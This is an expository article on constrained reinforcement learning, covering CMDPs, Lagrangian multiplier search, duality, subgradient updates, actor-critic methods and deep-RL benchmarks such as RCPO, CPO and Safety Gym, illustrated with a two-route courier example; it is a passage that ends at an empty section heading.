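# Safe reinforcement learning as a sequence of unconstrained problems

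## What a constrained problem is and how it becomes unconstrained ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in some environment. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the harm it does within bounds. Researchers often express this as a constrained problem, in which harm is a second quantity, separate from the reward, with its own upper limit. The usual algorithms maximise a single number and cannot directly enforce a limit on another. Many methods therefore solve a series of unconstrained problems instead, adjusting the reward each time according to how much harm the latest solution did.

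### The ordinary problem

At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The environment returns a numerical reward r(s_t, a_t) and moves to the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This model is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each available action in every state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

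The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The standard problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the expectation E averages over starting states, chance in the environment and the policy's own random choices. Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps, need only a reward at every step. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always among the best, and it is best from every starting state at once. An agent that only maximises reward never has to toss a coin. Constraints take that convenience away.

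### Cost and budget

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a), which measures the harm done at each step, and a budget b. The expected total cost J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π), with c in place of r. The problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

Papers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs for the model. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning without doing damage along the way. It is still in common use, for example in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how the method works. Some papers instead require a second reward to be at least some threshold. Flipping the signs of that reward and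 its threshold turns them into a cost and a budget.

One example is the grid world that Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) built for the experiments in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell and loses 0.01 for every step. Each step in a marked cell incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 5. So the agent may spend roughly five steps per episode, on average, in marked cells to reach the goal sooner.

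A policy counts as safe in this sense if its expected cost stays within b, even if some episodes far exceed it. With a budget of 0.2, a policy passes if it does damage of 0.2 in every episode, or if it does none in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 200 in the remaining one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe steps. In work on language-model agents, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) objects that an expected-cost limit does not directly express whether any individual request stayed within its allowance. Stricter definitions exist (*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sets out six alternatives), but the expected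 budget fits most easily with ordinary algorithms. It also applies only to the policy under evaluation and does not limit the damage an agent does while it is still learning.

### Why a budget will not fit, and a weight will

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm evaluates an action by what follows it. This is not enough when expected cost is limited, because whether the agent can take a high-cost action in one state and stay within the limit depends on what it does in other states, including ones the current episode will never reach.

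The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example, restated here in terms of cost. Each episode starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. From the left, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An episode that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of −1. The average cost per episode must not exceed 0. If half of all episodes start on the left, the negative cost of the other half offsets every move, so the best policy always moves right. If three quarters start on the left, the agent can move right only one time in three, and if all do, it can never move. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often episodes start there, even though the rewards and costs of its actions stay the same. An algorithm that stores one value for each action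 in each state cannot represent this dependence.

What such an algorithm can accept is a different reward. Choose a weight λ ≥ 0 and pay the agent r − λc at each step instead of r. Because an expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the return under this weighted reward is

E[ Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − λ c(s_t, a_t)) ] = J_r(π) − λ J_c(π).

Total harm now enters the objective through a per-step signal, so any algorithm that maximises reward can be used. Girstl and colleagues write that the constrained process looks like an ordinary one to the agent. The identity requires the same discount factor for reward and cost, a condition that Wachi and colleagues state but that is not always met in practice. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), for instance, the budget limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, but the learned estimate of future cost is discounted, so the method has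 to convert the budget into the units of the estimate.

Linearity also lets us apply the weight λ either before or after learning the values. The simple way is to train on r − λc directly. Girstl and colleagues point out that the learned value then depends on λ, so a large change in λ forces the network to relearn the whole function, which is slow. The alternative is to learn separate estimates for reward and cost and combine them only when λ is needed. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline in the field, does this by keeping separate value functions.

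With the budget put back in, the weighted objective becomes the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b).

The weight λ is its multiplier. For a fixed λ the extra term λb is a constant that no policy can influence, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the one that maximises the weighted reward. The constant matters once λ is free to move. Imagine an opponent who, after seeing the policy, picks the λ ≥ 0 that makes L smallest. Against a policy within budget the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_r(π). Against a policy over budget the opponent raises λ without end and drives L to minus infinity. Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the constrained problem over again, in another form. (If λ moves first and the policy responds, the best value that the policy can reach is the dual function of λ.)

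### Solve, measure, adjust

This still leaves open which λ to use. A designer could pick a fixed weight, and many do, under the name of reward shaping. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried fixed weights on simulated robots whose average motor torque was to stay below 25 per cent. A weight of 0.1 left the robot called Swimmer at 32.8 per cent. The same weight took HalfCheetah down to 13.9 per cent, but its reward fell from 2,989.5 with no penalty to −0.4. The researchers were proposing a competing, adaptive method, but the fixed-weight results are enough to show the problem. A designer may well know how much harm is tolerable, and can set a budget from that. Choosing a weight means deciding how much reward to give up to avoid each unit of harm, and the right amount depends on the task, the scale of the reward and what the agent is able to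 do.

The remedy is to let the measured cost set the weight. In its generic form the procedure is an outer loop around an ordinary algorithm, the inner solver:

```
SET      an objective, for example r − λc with λ = 0
SOLVE    run the inner solver on that objective to get a policy π
MEASURE  estimate the expected cost J_c(π)
ADJUST   the objective: raise λ if J_c(π) > b, lower it if J_c(π) < b
REPEAT   from SOLVE until a stopping test passes, then return a policy
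```

Girstl and colleagues use a typical adjustment at the end of each episode, λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − b)), where C is the cost of that episode and α is a step size. The rule is gradient descent on the Lagrangian L in λ, since the slope of L with respect to λ is b − J_c(π). The penalty for harm therefore grows for as long as the agent does too much of it.

The loop is appealing because almost any method can fill the SOLVE line. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) requires only a routine that returns a nearly optimal policy for a given scalar reward, and another that estimates the policy's long-run measurements. The second routine is easy to supply when the agent can play more episodes, but much harder when the only data are old records of other policies' behaviour. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) worked in that harder setting in *Batch Policy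 Learning under Constraints*, and had to develop a separate estimator for their candidate policies' long-run measurements.

### A courier with two routes

A small example shows what the loop can and cannot achieve. A courier makes one delivery per episode and chooses between two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but causes expected damage of 0.5 to the parcel. The long route earns 6 and causes no damage. The limit on expected damage is 0.2.

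| Policy | Expected reward | Expected damage | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Always long | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Short with probability 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.2 | Yes |

If the courier takes the short route with probability p, the expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and the expected damage is 0.5p. Reward rises with p, so the best p is the largest the budget permits. Since 0.5p ≤ 0.2, that is p = 0.4, which gives an expected reward of 7.6. The best deterministic policy within the budget earns 6.

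So the optimal policy is random, which it never has to be in an ordinary MDP. The amount of randomness is usually small. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a problem with L constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most L states. Even so, no weight λ makes the reward r − λc single out p = 0.4. The short route is worth 10 − 0.5λ under this reward and the long route is worth 6, so the inner solver should always choose the short route when λ is below 8 and the long route when λ is above 8. At exactly 8 the routes tie, and every value of p is equally good. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that knowing the right multiplier reduces a CMDP to one ordinary problem.

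The loop can still find the answer if it keeps its old policies. Suppose it measures expected damage exactly and uses the adjustment rule above. Whenever the solver returns the short route, damage is 0.3 over budget and λ rises by 0.3α. Whenever it returns the long route, damage is 0.2 under budget and λ falls by 0.2α. Once λ hovers around 8, the rises and falls have to balance, so the solver returns the short route in two rounds out of five. The proportion of 0.4 therefore appears across the saved policies, although no single round produces it.

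A mixture policy uses that record. It is a set of stored policies, each with a probability attached. Before each episode, the agent draws one at random and follows it to the end. The mixture's expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of its members' rewards and costs, as Le and colleagues note. Drawing "always short" with probability 0.4 and "always long" with probability 0.6 therefore gives damage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and a reward of 7.6. The individual policies need not all be safe. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) acknowledges that the policy drawn from its mixtures for a given episode may miss the threshold that the mixture meets in expectation. In the courier example, the agent draws "always short" on average two days in five, and the expected damage on those days is two and a half times the budget.

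In a one-step problem it makes no difference whether the courier draws a policy or an action. In longer problems, the courier draws a policy from a mixture once per episode, but draws an action from an ordinary random policy at every step. Both can achieve the same expected discounted reward and cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to build a single random policy that matches a mixture on both. In each state, the policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's discounted visits to the state. These shares are hard to estimate in a large problem.

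Some people object to policies that choose actions at random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and the blog post raises the problem of explaining a random decision to a customer. But requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward and also makes the problem harder to solve. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so the first paper approximates the best policy efficiently instead. In problems with continuous states and actions, however, deterministic policies are enough under technical assumptions, as *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains.

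Methods that follow the loop differ in their objective, in how often they update λ, and in what they return. Many keep r − λc as the objective and change only λ, while others add further penalty terms for going over budget. Some run the inner solver nearly to convergence before changing λ, as Le and colleagues do. Others alternate one small improvement of the policy with one small change of λ, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. When training stops, some methods return the whole stored mixture and others return just the last policy, which for the courier may well be the same route every day.

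## Searching for the right multiplier, 1985 to 2012

Multiplier search for CMDPs came out of operations research, where analysts often knew the transition probabilities and did not have to learn them. They could write the whole constrained problem as a linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, dates such programmes for ordinary Markov decision problems to 1960 and knew of no other method that could handle added constraints. An older note, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, had already applied Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which solves a large linear programme by giving the shared constraints weights like the multiplier λ, solving the rest with those weights, and then revising them.

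### The constrained problem as a linear programme

The unknowns in the programme are the entries of the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ],

where 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Expected reward is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and expected cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a), both linear in x. Neither is linear in the policy's own action probabilities, because a change to an early action also changes how often later states come up.

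Visits have to balance. If μ(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in state s′ and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving there from s after action a, then

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′.

Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). So solving the CMDP means maximising Σ x r subject to the balance equations, x ≥ 0 and Σ x c ≤ b. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* present this for discounted costs. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) call the equivalence well known and credit it to Altman's 1999 book. For the courier, the linear programme is to maximise 10x_short + 6x_long subject to x_short + x_long = 1 and 0.5x_short ≤ 0.2, with both unknowns non-negative.

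An optimal policy needs little randomness because some optimal solution of the programme lies at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of balance equations and budget rows. The programme has one balance equation per state and one row for each of the L budgets. Each state the policy visits needs at least one positive unknown, so at most L remain for additional actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the corresponding bound for countably many states.

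### Why the best multiplier leaves no gap

The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ:

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b) ].

Let π* be the best policy within budget and J* its reward. For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least L(π*, λ) = J* + λ(b − J_c(π*)), which is at least J*. Every value of the dual function is therefore an upper bound on the reward attainable within the budget, a property called weak duality. Strong duality holds when the lowest of these bounds equals J*, so that the duality gap is zero.

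The proof assumes Slater's condition: some policy π₀ has a cost strictly below the budget, J_c(π₀) < b.

Each policy can be plotted as a point with its excess cost, u = J_c(π) − b, on the horizontal axis and its reward, w, on the vertical axis. The occupancy measures x form a convex set because linear equations and inequalities define it. Since u and w are linear in x up to a constant, the points also form a convex set. Let A be this set together with every point that is worse than one of its points, meaning further right, lower or both. A is also convex.

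Now take the vertical half-line of points with zero excess cost and a reward above J*. It cannot meet A, because a shared point would mean that some policy within budget earns more than J*. A straight line separates any two disjoint convex sets in the plane, so there are numbers g and h, not both zero, with

g w − h u ≤ g J* for every point (u, w) in A.

Neither g nor h can be negative, because A extends without limit downwards and to the right, so a negative value of either would make the left side arbitrarily large.

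Could g be zero? Then h would be positive and the inequality would reduce to u ≥ 0 for every policy, so no policy would cost less than b. Slater's condition rules this out, and the proof uses it nowhere else. Dividing by g and writing λ* for h/g gives

J_r(π) − λ* (J_c(π) − b) ≤ J* for every policy π.

The left side is L(π, λ*), so D(λ*) ≤ J*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, and the two are equal.

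Substituting π₀ into the last inequality also gives an upper bound on the multiplier: λ* ≤ (J* − J_r(π₀)) / (b − J_c(π₀)). For the courier, with "always long" as π₀, the bound is (7.6 − 6) / 0.2 = 8, which here equals λ*. If the safest policy is only just within budget, the bound is large, and the right multiplier may be too.

With finitely many states and actions, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees a finite λ* even without slack, provided some policy meets the budget. With infinitely many actions and no slack, a finite λ* may not exist. Suppose an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1, earns √a and causes a cost of a, with a budget of 0, so it has to pick 0. For any λ above one half, √a − λa is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), which is over budget. The dual function is then 1/(4λ), which approaches the correct value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the duality gap is zero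 but no finite λ* exists.

The convexity in the proof depends on allowing every randomised policy. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them, and researchers began studying this problem in 2019.

### One constraint and the critical multiplier

Beutler and Ross (1985) wrote *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* with communication networks and computers in mind, which handle so many messages or jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters. They therefore maximise long-run average reward subject to a limit on long-run average cost. They assume that one state can be reached from every other under any deterministic policy, which prevents the process from settling permanently into separate regions. They then find the best policy for the single reward r − λc by solving the ordinary dynamic programming equation, and study how the solution changes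 with λ.

As λ rises, the cost of the optimal policy never does. To see this, let π be optimal at λ and π′ at a larger value λ′. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π) ≥ J_r(π′) − λ J_c(π′)

J_r(π′) − λ′ J_c(π′) ≥ J_r(π) − λ′ J_c(π).

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (λ′ − λ)(J_c(π) − J_c(π′)) ≥ 0. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the cost falls in steps as λ rises, and the budget usually lies between two of these cost levels. Beutler and Ross define the critical multiplier as the smallest λ (strictly, the infimum) at which the optimal policy's cost is within budget.

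They remark only that solving the dynamic programming equation repeatedly would find the optimum in principle. Since cost moves in one direction as λ increases, bisection is the natural way to choose which values to try. It starts with one λ that is too low and one that is too high, solves at the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the critical value. For the courier, a search starting from 0 and 10 gets the short route at 5 and 7.5, then the long route at 8.75 and 8.125. Each solution halves the interval around the critical value of 8.

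The courier's dual function is

D(λ) = max(10 − 0.5λ, 6) + 0.2λ.

The dual function equals 10 − 0.3λ below λ = 8 and 6 + 0.2λ above it, so its minimum is 7.6, at λ = 8. By strong duality, this is the best reward within the budget. Solving the problem at λ = 8 is not guaranteed to produce the best policy, because the two routes tie there and the solver may return either one or any mixture of them.

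Beutler and Ross keep two policies, obtained as limits from below and above the critical value of the multiplier λ. Both are optimal at the critical value, but one has an average cost above the budget b and the other below it. At every step the agent tosses a biased coin to choose which policy to follow, with the bias set so that the average cost equals b. The resulting policy is optimal among all policies within budget, because if a policy f is optimal for the weighted reward at some λ ≥ 0 and costs exactly b, then any policy π within budget satisfies J_r(f) ≥ J_r(π) + λ(b − J_c(π)) ≥ J_r(π).

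A coin that chooses between two policies at every step is harder to calibrate than one tossed once per episode, because the choices affect which states the process visits. The resulting cost is therefore not simply the weighted average of the two policies' costs, though Beutler and Ross note that it is tempting to assume so. They argue instead that the cost changes continuously from below the budget to above it as the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, so some bias meets the budget exactly. They also warn that mixing two policies with equal weighted returns step by step can do worse than either policy alone. This cannot happen if both policies satisfy the dynamic programming equation, because every action either one takes is then optimal under the same values.

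Choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode avoids the calibration problem. If the policies have costs K_low and K_high, the agent chooses the higher-cost one with probability (b − K_low) / (K_high − K_low).

If the best unconstrained policy is already within budget, the critical multiplier is 0. If the budget equals the lowest attainable cost, the critical multiplier may be infinite, as in the √a example. Beutler and Ross acknowledge that their Lagrangian formulation cannot treat that case. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* later gave a finite-state approximation that, unlike the earlier ones he compares it with, requires no Slater-type condition.

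### Several constraints and the subgradient update

With several budgets there are several multipliers, and no single interval to halve. The dual function's slope still indicates which way to move. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope b − J_c(π). The dual function is the highest of these lines at each λ, which makes it convex, with kinks where the best policy changes. The line belonging to the solver's policy touches the dual function at the current λ and lies on or below it everywhere else. Its slope is called a subgradient and does the work of a derivative at the kinks. Stepping against it gives the adjustment rule of the generic loop, now with one multiplier for each constraint i:

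λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (J_ci(π) − b_i)),

where J_ci and b_i are the expected cost and budget of constraint i and η is the step size. However many constraints there are, one solve gives the slope for all of them, as long as someone measures each cost of the resulting policy.

We run the update on the courier's problem with η = 10, starting from λ = 0.5. The solver picks the short route whenever λ is below 8.

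| Round | λ | Route | Damage minus budget | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Short | +0.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | Short | +0.3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | Short | +0.3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | Long | −0.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | Short | +0.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 10.5 | Long | −0.2 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 8.5 | Long | −0.2 | 6.5 |

Round 8 starts from 6.5 again, so the multiplier repeats the cycle 6.5, 9.5, 7.5, 10.5, 8.5 indefinitely. Two rounds in five use the short route, which is the share needed for the multiplier's rises and falls to cancel. The mix of routes is therefore right on average over the cycle, though not in any single round.

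The average cost comes out right because each round adds η times that round's overshoot to λ, unless the update cuts λ off at zero. The total overshoot is therefore the overall change in λ divided by η, or less if there is a cut-off. If λ stays bounded, the average overshoot over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the courier's run λ never exceeds 10.5, so the total overshoot is at most (10.5 − 0.5) / 10 = 1, and after 100 rounds the average damage is at most 0.01 over budget.

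A smaller step makes λ swing less, but the solver still jumps between the two routes. With η = 1, λ ends up moving between 7.8 and 8.3. Even if the steps shrink towards zero slowly enough for λ to converge to 8, the solver still switches routes whenever λ crosses 8.

A courier who makes deliveries indefinitely could use the alternation itself as the policy. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that, with a single limit on long-run average cost, a round-robin type of policy with no randomness is optimal. The courier could repeat the sequence short, long, short, long, long. Keeping only the latest policy loses this sequence. Ding, Wei and colleagues link this kind of oscillation in Lagrangian methods to constraint violations and sensitivity to settings. Methods that make the final policy itself converge appeared from 2022 onward.

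### Learning from samples

So far, each round has relied on known transition probabilities and an exact solution. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, replaced both with learning. They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as one in which a chemical plant explodes. This probability is an ordinary expected cost, because it equals the expected undiscounted total when an episode incurs a cost of 1 for reaching an error state and 0 otherwise.

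The agent maximises ξJ_r − J_c, so ξ corresponds to 1/λ. The search starts at ξ = 0, where the agent ignores reward and learns the least risky policy it can. This also shows whether the risk limit can be met. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, relearning the policy each time, until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. The inner solver resembles Q-learning but keeps separate estimates of reward and risk, and learning for each new ξ starts from the previous estimates.

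Geibel and Wysotzki call the method a heuristic. They restrict it to deterministic policies, partly so that the agent's behaviour is predictable, and accept that the result will generally be feasible but suboptimal. In the courier example, the search would keep the long route until ξ passed 1/8, when expected damage would jump from 0 to 0.5. It would then go back to the long route, for a reward of 6 where 7.6 is available. The method can also violate the condition on discount factors. When reward is discounted and risk is not, the weighted problem is no longer an ordinary MDP and learning may oscillate. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore discount risk during learning, which understates it, and use the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ.

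Geibel and Wysotzki's main experiment controlled the outflow of a tank over 16 time steps. The aim was to keep the outflow near a target while keeping the tank level within a set range with a given probability. With a 10 per cent chance of failure allowed, the learned controllers had an average squared deviation from the target of 0.02, against 0.0484 for an analytical method published in 2002. But the learned controllers could react to the tank level, while the analytical method fixed all 16 outflows in advance. Most of the advantage seems to have come from this feedback, because learned controllers that also fixed their outflows in advance did worse than the analytical method at 10 per cent (0.0622) and slightly better at 20 per cent (0.0104 against 0.0123).

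Even with a warm start, this search must let the policy settle before each change of weight. Borkar (2005) removed the nested loop in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a running estimate of how good that policy is. The constrained version adds a multiplier and updates all three as the data arrive. The multiplier still follows the subgradient update, but with sampled costs in place of the exact J_c(π).

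The penalty can be adjusted using a half-trained policy because the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Let α_t be the policy's step size at time t and η_t the multiplier's. Both shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so neither the policy nor the multiplier stalls before reaching its target. The sums of their squares are finite, so sampling noise averages out. The ratio η_t / α_t tends to zero, so the multiplier becomes ever slower relative to the policy. Steps of t^(−0.6) for the policy and 1/t for the multiplier satisfy all of these conditions. By step 10,000 the multiplier's step is about 1/40 of the policy's, and by step 1,000,000 it is about 1/250.

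Because λ changes much more slowly than the policy, the policy has time to approach the best response to the current weight. The measured cost is then close to the cost that a full solve would have produced, so the updates to λ follow approximately the same path as descent on the dual function. Changing λ also changes the policy, but Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from economics to show that the slope does not need to account for this. At a maximum, small changes in the policy have no first-order effect on the Lagrangian, so the derivative of the dual function is just b − J_c(π).

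Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, presented what he describes as the first such algorithm to combine several inequality constraints with function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a formula that has adjustable parameters. That algorithm used discounted costs. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated long-run averages and proved that their algorithm converges almost surely (with probability 1) to a locally optimal solution. The result is asymptotic, so it puts no bound on how many steps the algorithm takes or how much harm it does on the way. Because the solution is only locally optimal, a quite different policy might be better, whereas the linear programme finds the best policy. When they tested the algorithm on routing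 jobs through a network of queues, with limits on average queue length, it converged to a point that met the constraints. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, later analysed the finite-time behaviour of a method of this type that learns from a single continuous trajectory.

The separation of speeds is easiest to justify when the best policy changes smoothly with λ, but the courier's best policy jumps from one route to the other at λ = 8. If p is the probability of taking the short route, the weighted reward changes with p at the rate 4 − 0.5λ. That rate is 0.5 at λ = 7, 0.05 at λ = 7.9, and zero at λ = 8. The policy update, which was supposed to be fast, therefore becomes slow near the jump.

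## Lagrangian methods in deep reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2026

In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy and the value estimates. Training a network to convergence for every value of the multiplier λ would take far too long, so researchers kept Borkar's arrangement of learning the policy and λ together. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical configuration. For each update of λ, the agent acts for 20,000 steps and PPO makes up to 40 passes over the resulting data. Ten million steps of training therefore include only 500 updates of λ, each based on the cost of a policy that is still changing.

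### Putting the penalty inside the critic

Tessler and colleagues designed Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) for constraints that an ordinary critic cannot learn. A critic usually learns by comparing its estimate at one step with the reward just received plus its estimate at the next step. This works for quantities that add up from step to step. Tessler and colleagues wanted to limit their robots' average torque over an episode, which a critic cannot learn this way because the average also depends on the episode's length. The standard alternative was to learn from the total at the end of each episode, which is a noisy signal.

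RCPO trains the critic on the weighted reward r − λc with ordinary discounting, so the policy learns from a discounted proxy for the constraint. It updates the multiplier λ using the real constraint, measured over whole episodes. The critic has the largest step size, the policy a smaller one and λ the smallest. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges almost surely to a policy that satisfies the real constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost also satisfies it. This assumption is plausible for the robots, since applying no torque minimises both the discounted cost and the real one. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy earns a high reward.

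In a grid world modelled on a Mars rover, where shorter paths to the goal pass more rocks, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that learns from whole-episode totals. This was true with the probability of crashing limited to 1 per cent and to 50 per cent. The larger test of RCPO used the same six simulated robots and the same 25 per cent limit on torque as the test of fixed weights.

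| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Reward, no penalty | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,610.7 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313.1 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

Three of the six policies end slightly over the limit, and Ant's uses much less torque than allowed. A fixed weight of 0.1 did about as well on Ant (a reward of 1,012.2 at 16.6 per cent torque). RCPO did worst on Walker2d, where the policy trained with no penalty already meets the limit. The right multiplier was therefore close to zero, yet RCPO lost more than 80 per cent of the reward. Presumably λ rose while early policies were using too much torque, and the network then settled on a poor way of walking. A network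 trained under a heavy penalty may not recover even if the multiplier later falls.

### Safety Gym and the comparison with CPO

Results are hard to compare when each paper builds its own test, so in 2019 Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robots range from Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane, to the four-legged Doggo. An unsafe step normally has a cost of 1, so the usual budget of 25 allows about 25 unsafe steps per episode. The successor, Safety-Gymnasium, adds tasks, including some that limit a walking robot's speed. The number in a task name such as Goal1 is its difficulty level.

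The main rival to the Lagrangian methods on these tasks was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO keeps the constraint and solves a small constrained problem at every policy update. Let π_k be the current policy, and let the advantage A_r(s, a) be the extra future reward from taking action a in state s instead of acting as π_k normally would. A_c is the same quantity for cost. CPO looks for the policy π that solves

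maximise E[A_r(s, a)], subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where the states come from π_k, the actions come from π, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. The limit δ keeps the two policies close enough for the prediction to hold.

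Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list what goes wrong in practice. CPO replaces the objective and constraints with Taylor approximations, then needs the inverse of a matrix with one row for every parameter in the network, which it can only approximate. The resulting errors often push the policy over budget, and CPO must then spend extra updates on recovery. Even an exact solution comes with a weak guarantee. The new policy's cost is at most

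b + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02 the last term is 1,980ε, so an ε of only 0.01 already permits a discounted cost of about 20 over budget.

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, two simple Lagrangian algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, performed as well as the more complex CPO or better, according to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an older relative of PPO that also limits how far each update moves the policy. In the experiments in *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, Lagrangian methods also did best on safety, followed by methods of the CPO type. The CPO-type methods kept reward close to that of unconstrained learning but sacrificed safety to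 do so, especially on robots with many joints. Robot arms were an exception, because the Lagrangian methods had trouble earning any reward on them.

Sometimes neither CPO nor a Lagrangian method reduces cost much. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the costs incurred during training on the Car Goal task. The average was 19.88 without a constraint, 16.75 with CPO and 16.65 with TRPO-Lagrangian, and the two constrained methods had the same task score. In the worst tenth of cases, the cost was at least 53 with CPO and 51 with TRPO-Lagrangian.

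The alternative that Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed brings the multiplier back. They show that if the policy could be any function at all, the solution of CPO's constrained problem would have the form

π(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp( (A_r(s, a) − λ A_c(s, a)) / τ ),

where τ controls how far the policy moves. Their algorithm trains the network towards this target. It keeps τ fixed and adjusts λ with the ordinary update. On six walking robots with speed limits, it earned more than CPO and the two Lagrangian baselines on five, while roughly respecting the limits.

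### Why the cost swings around its budget

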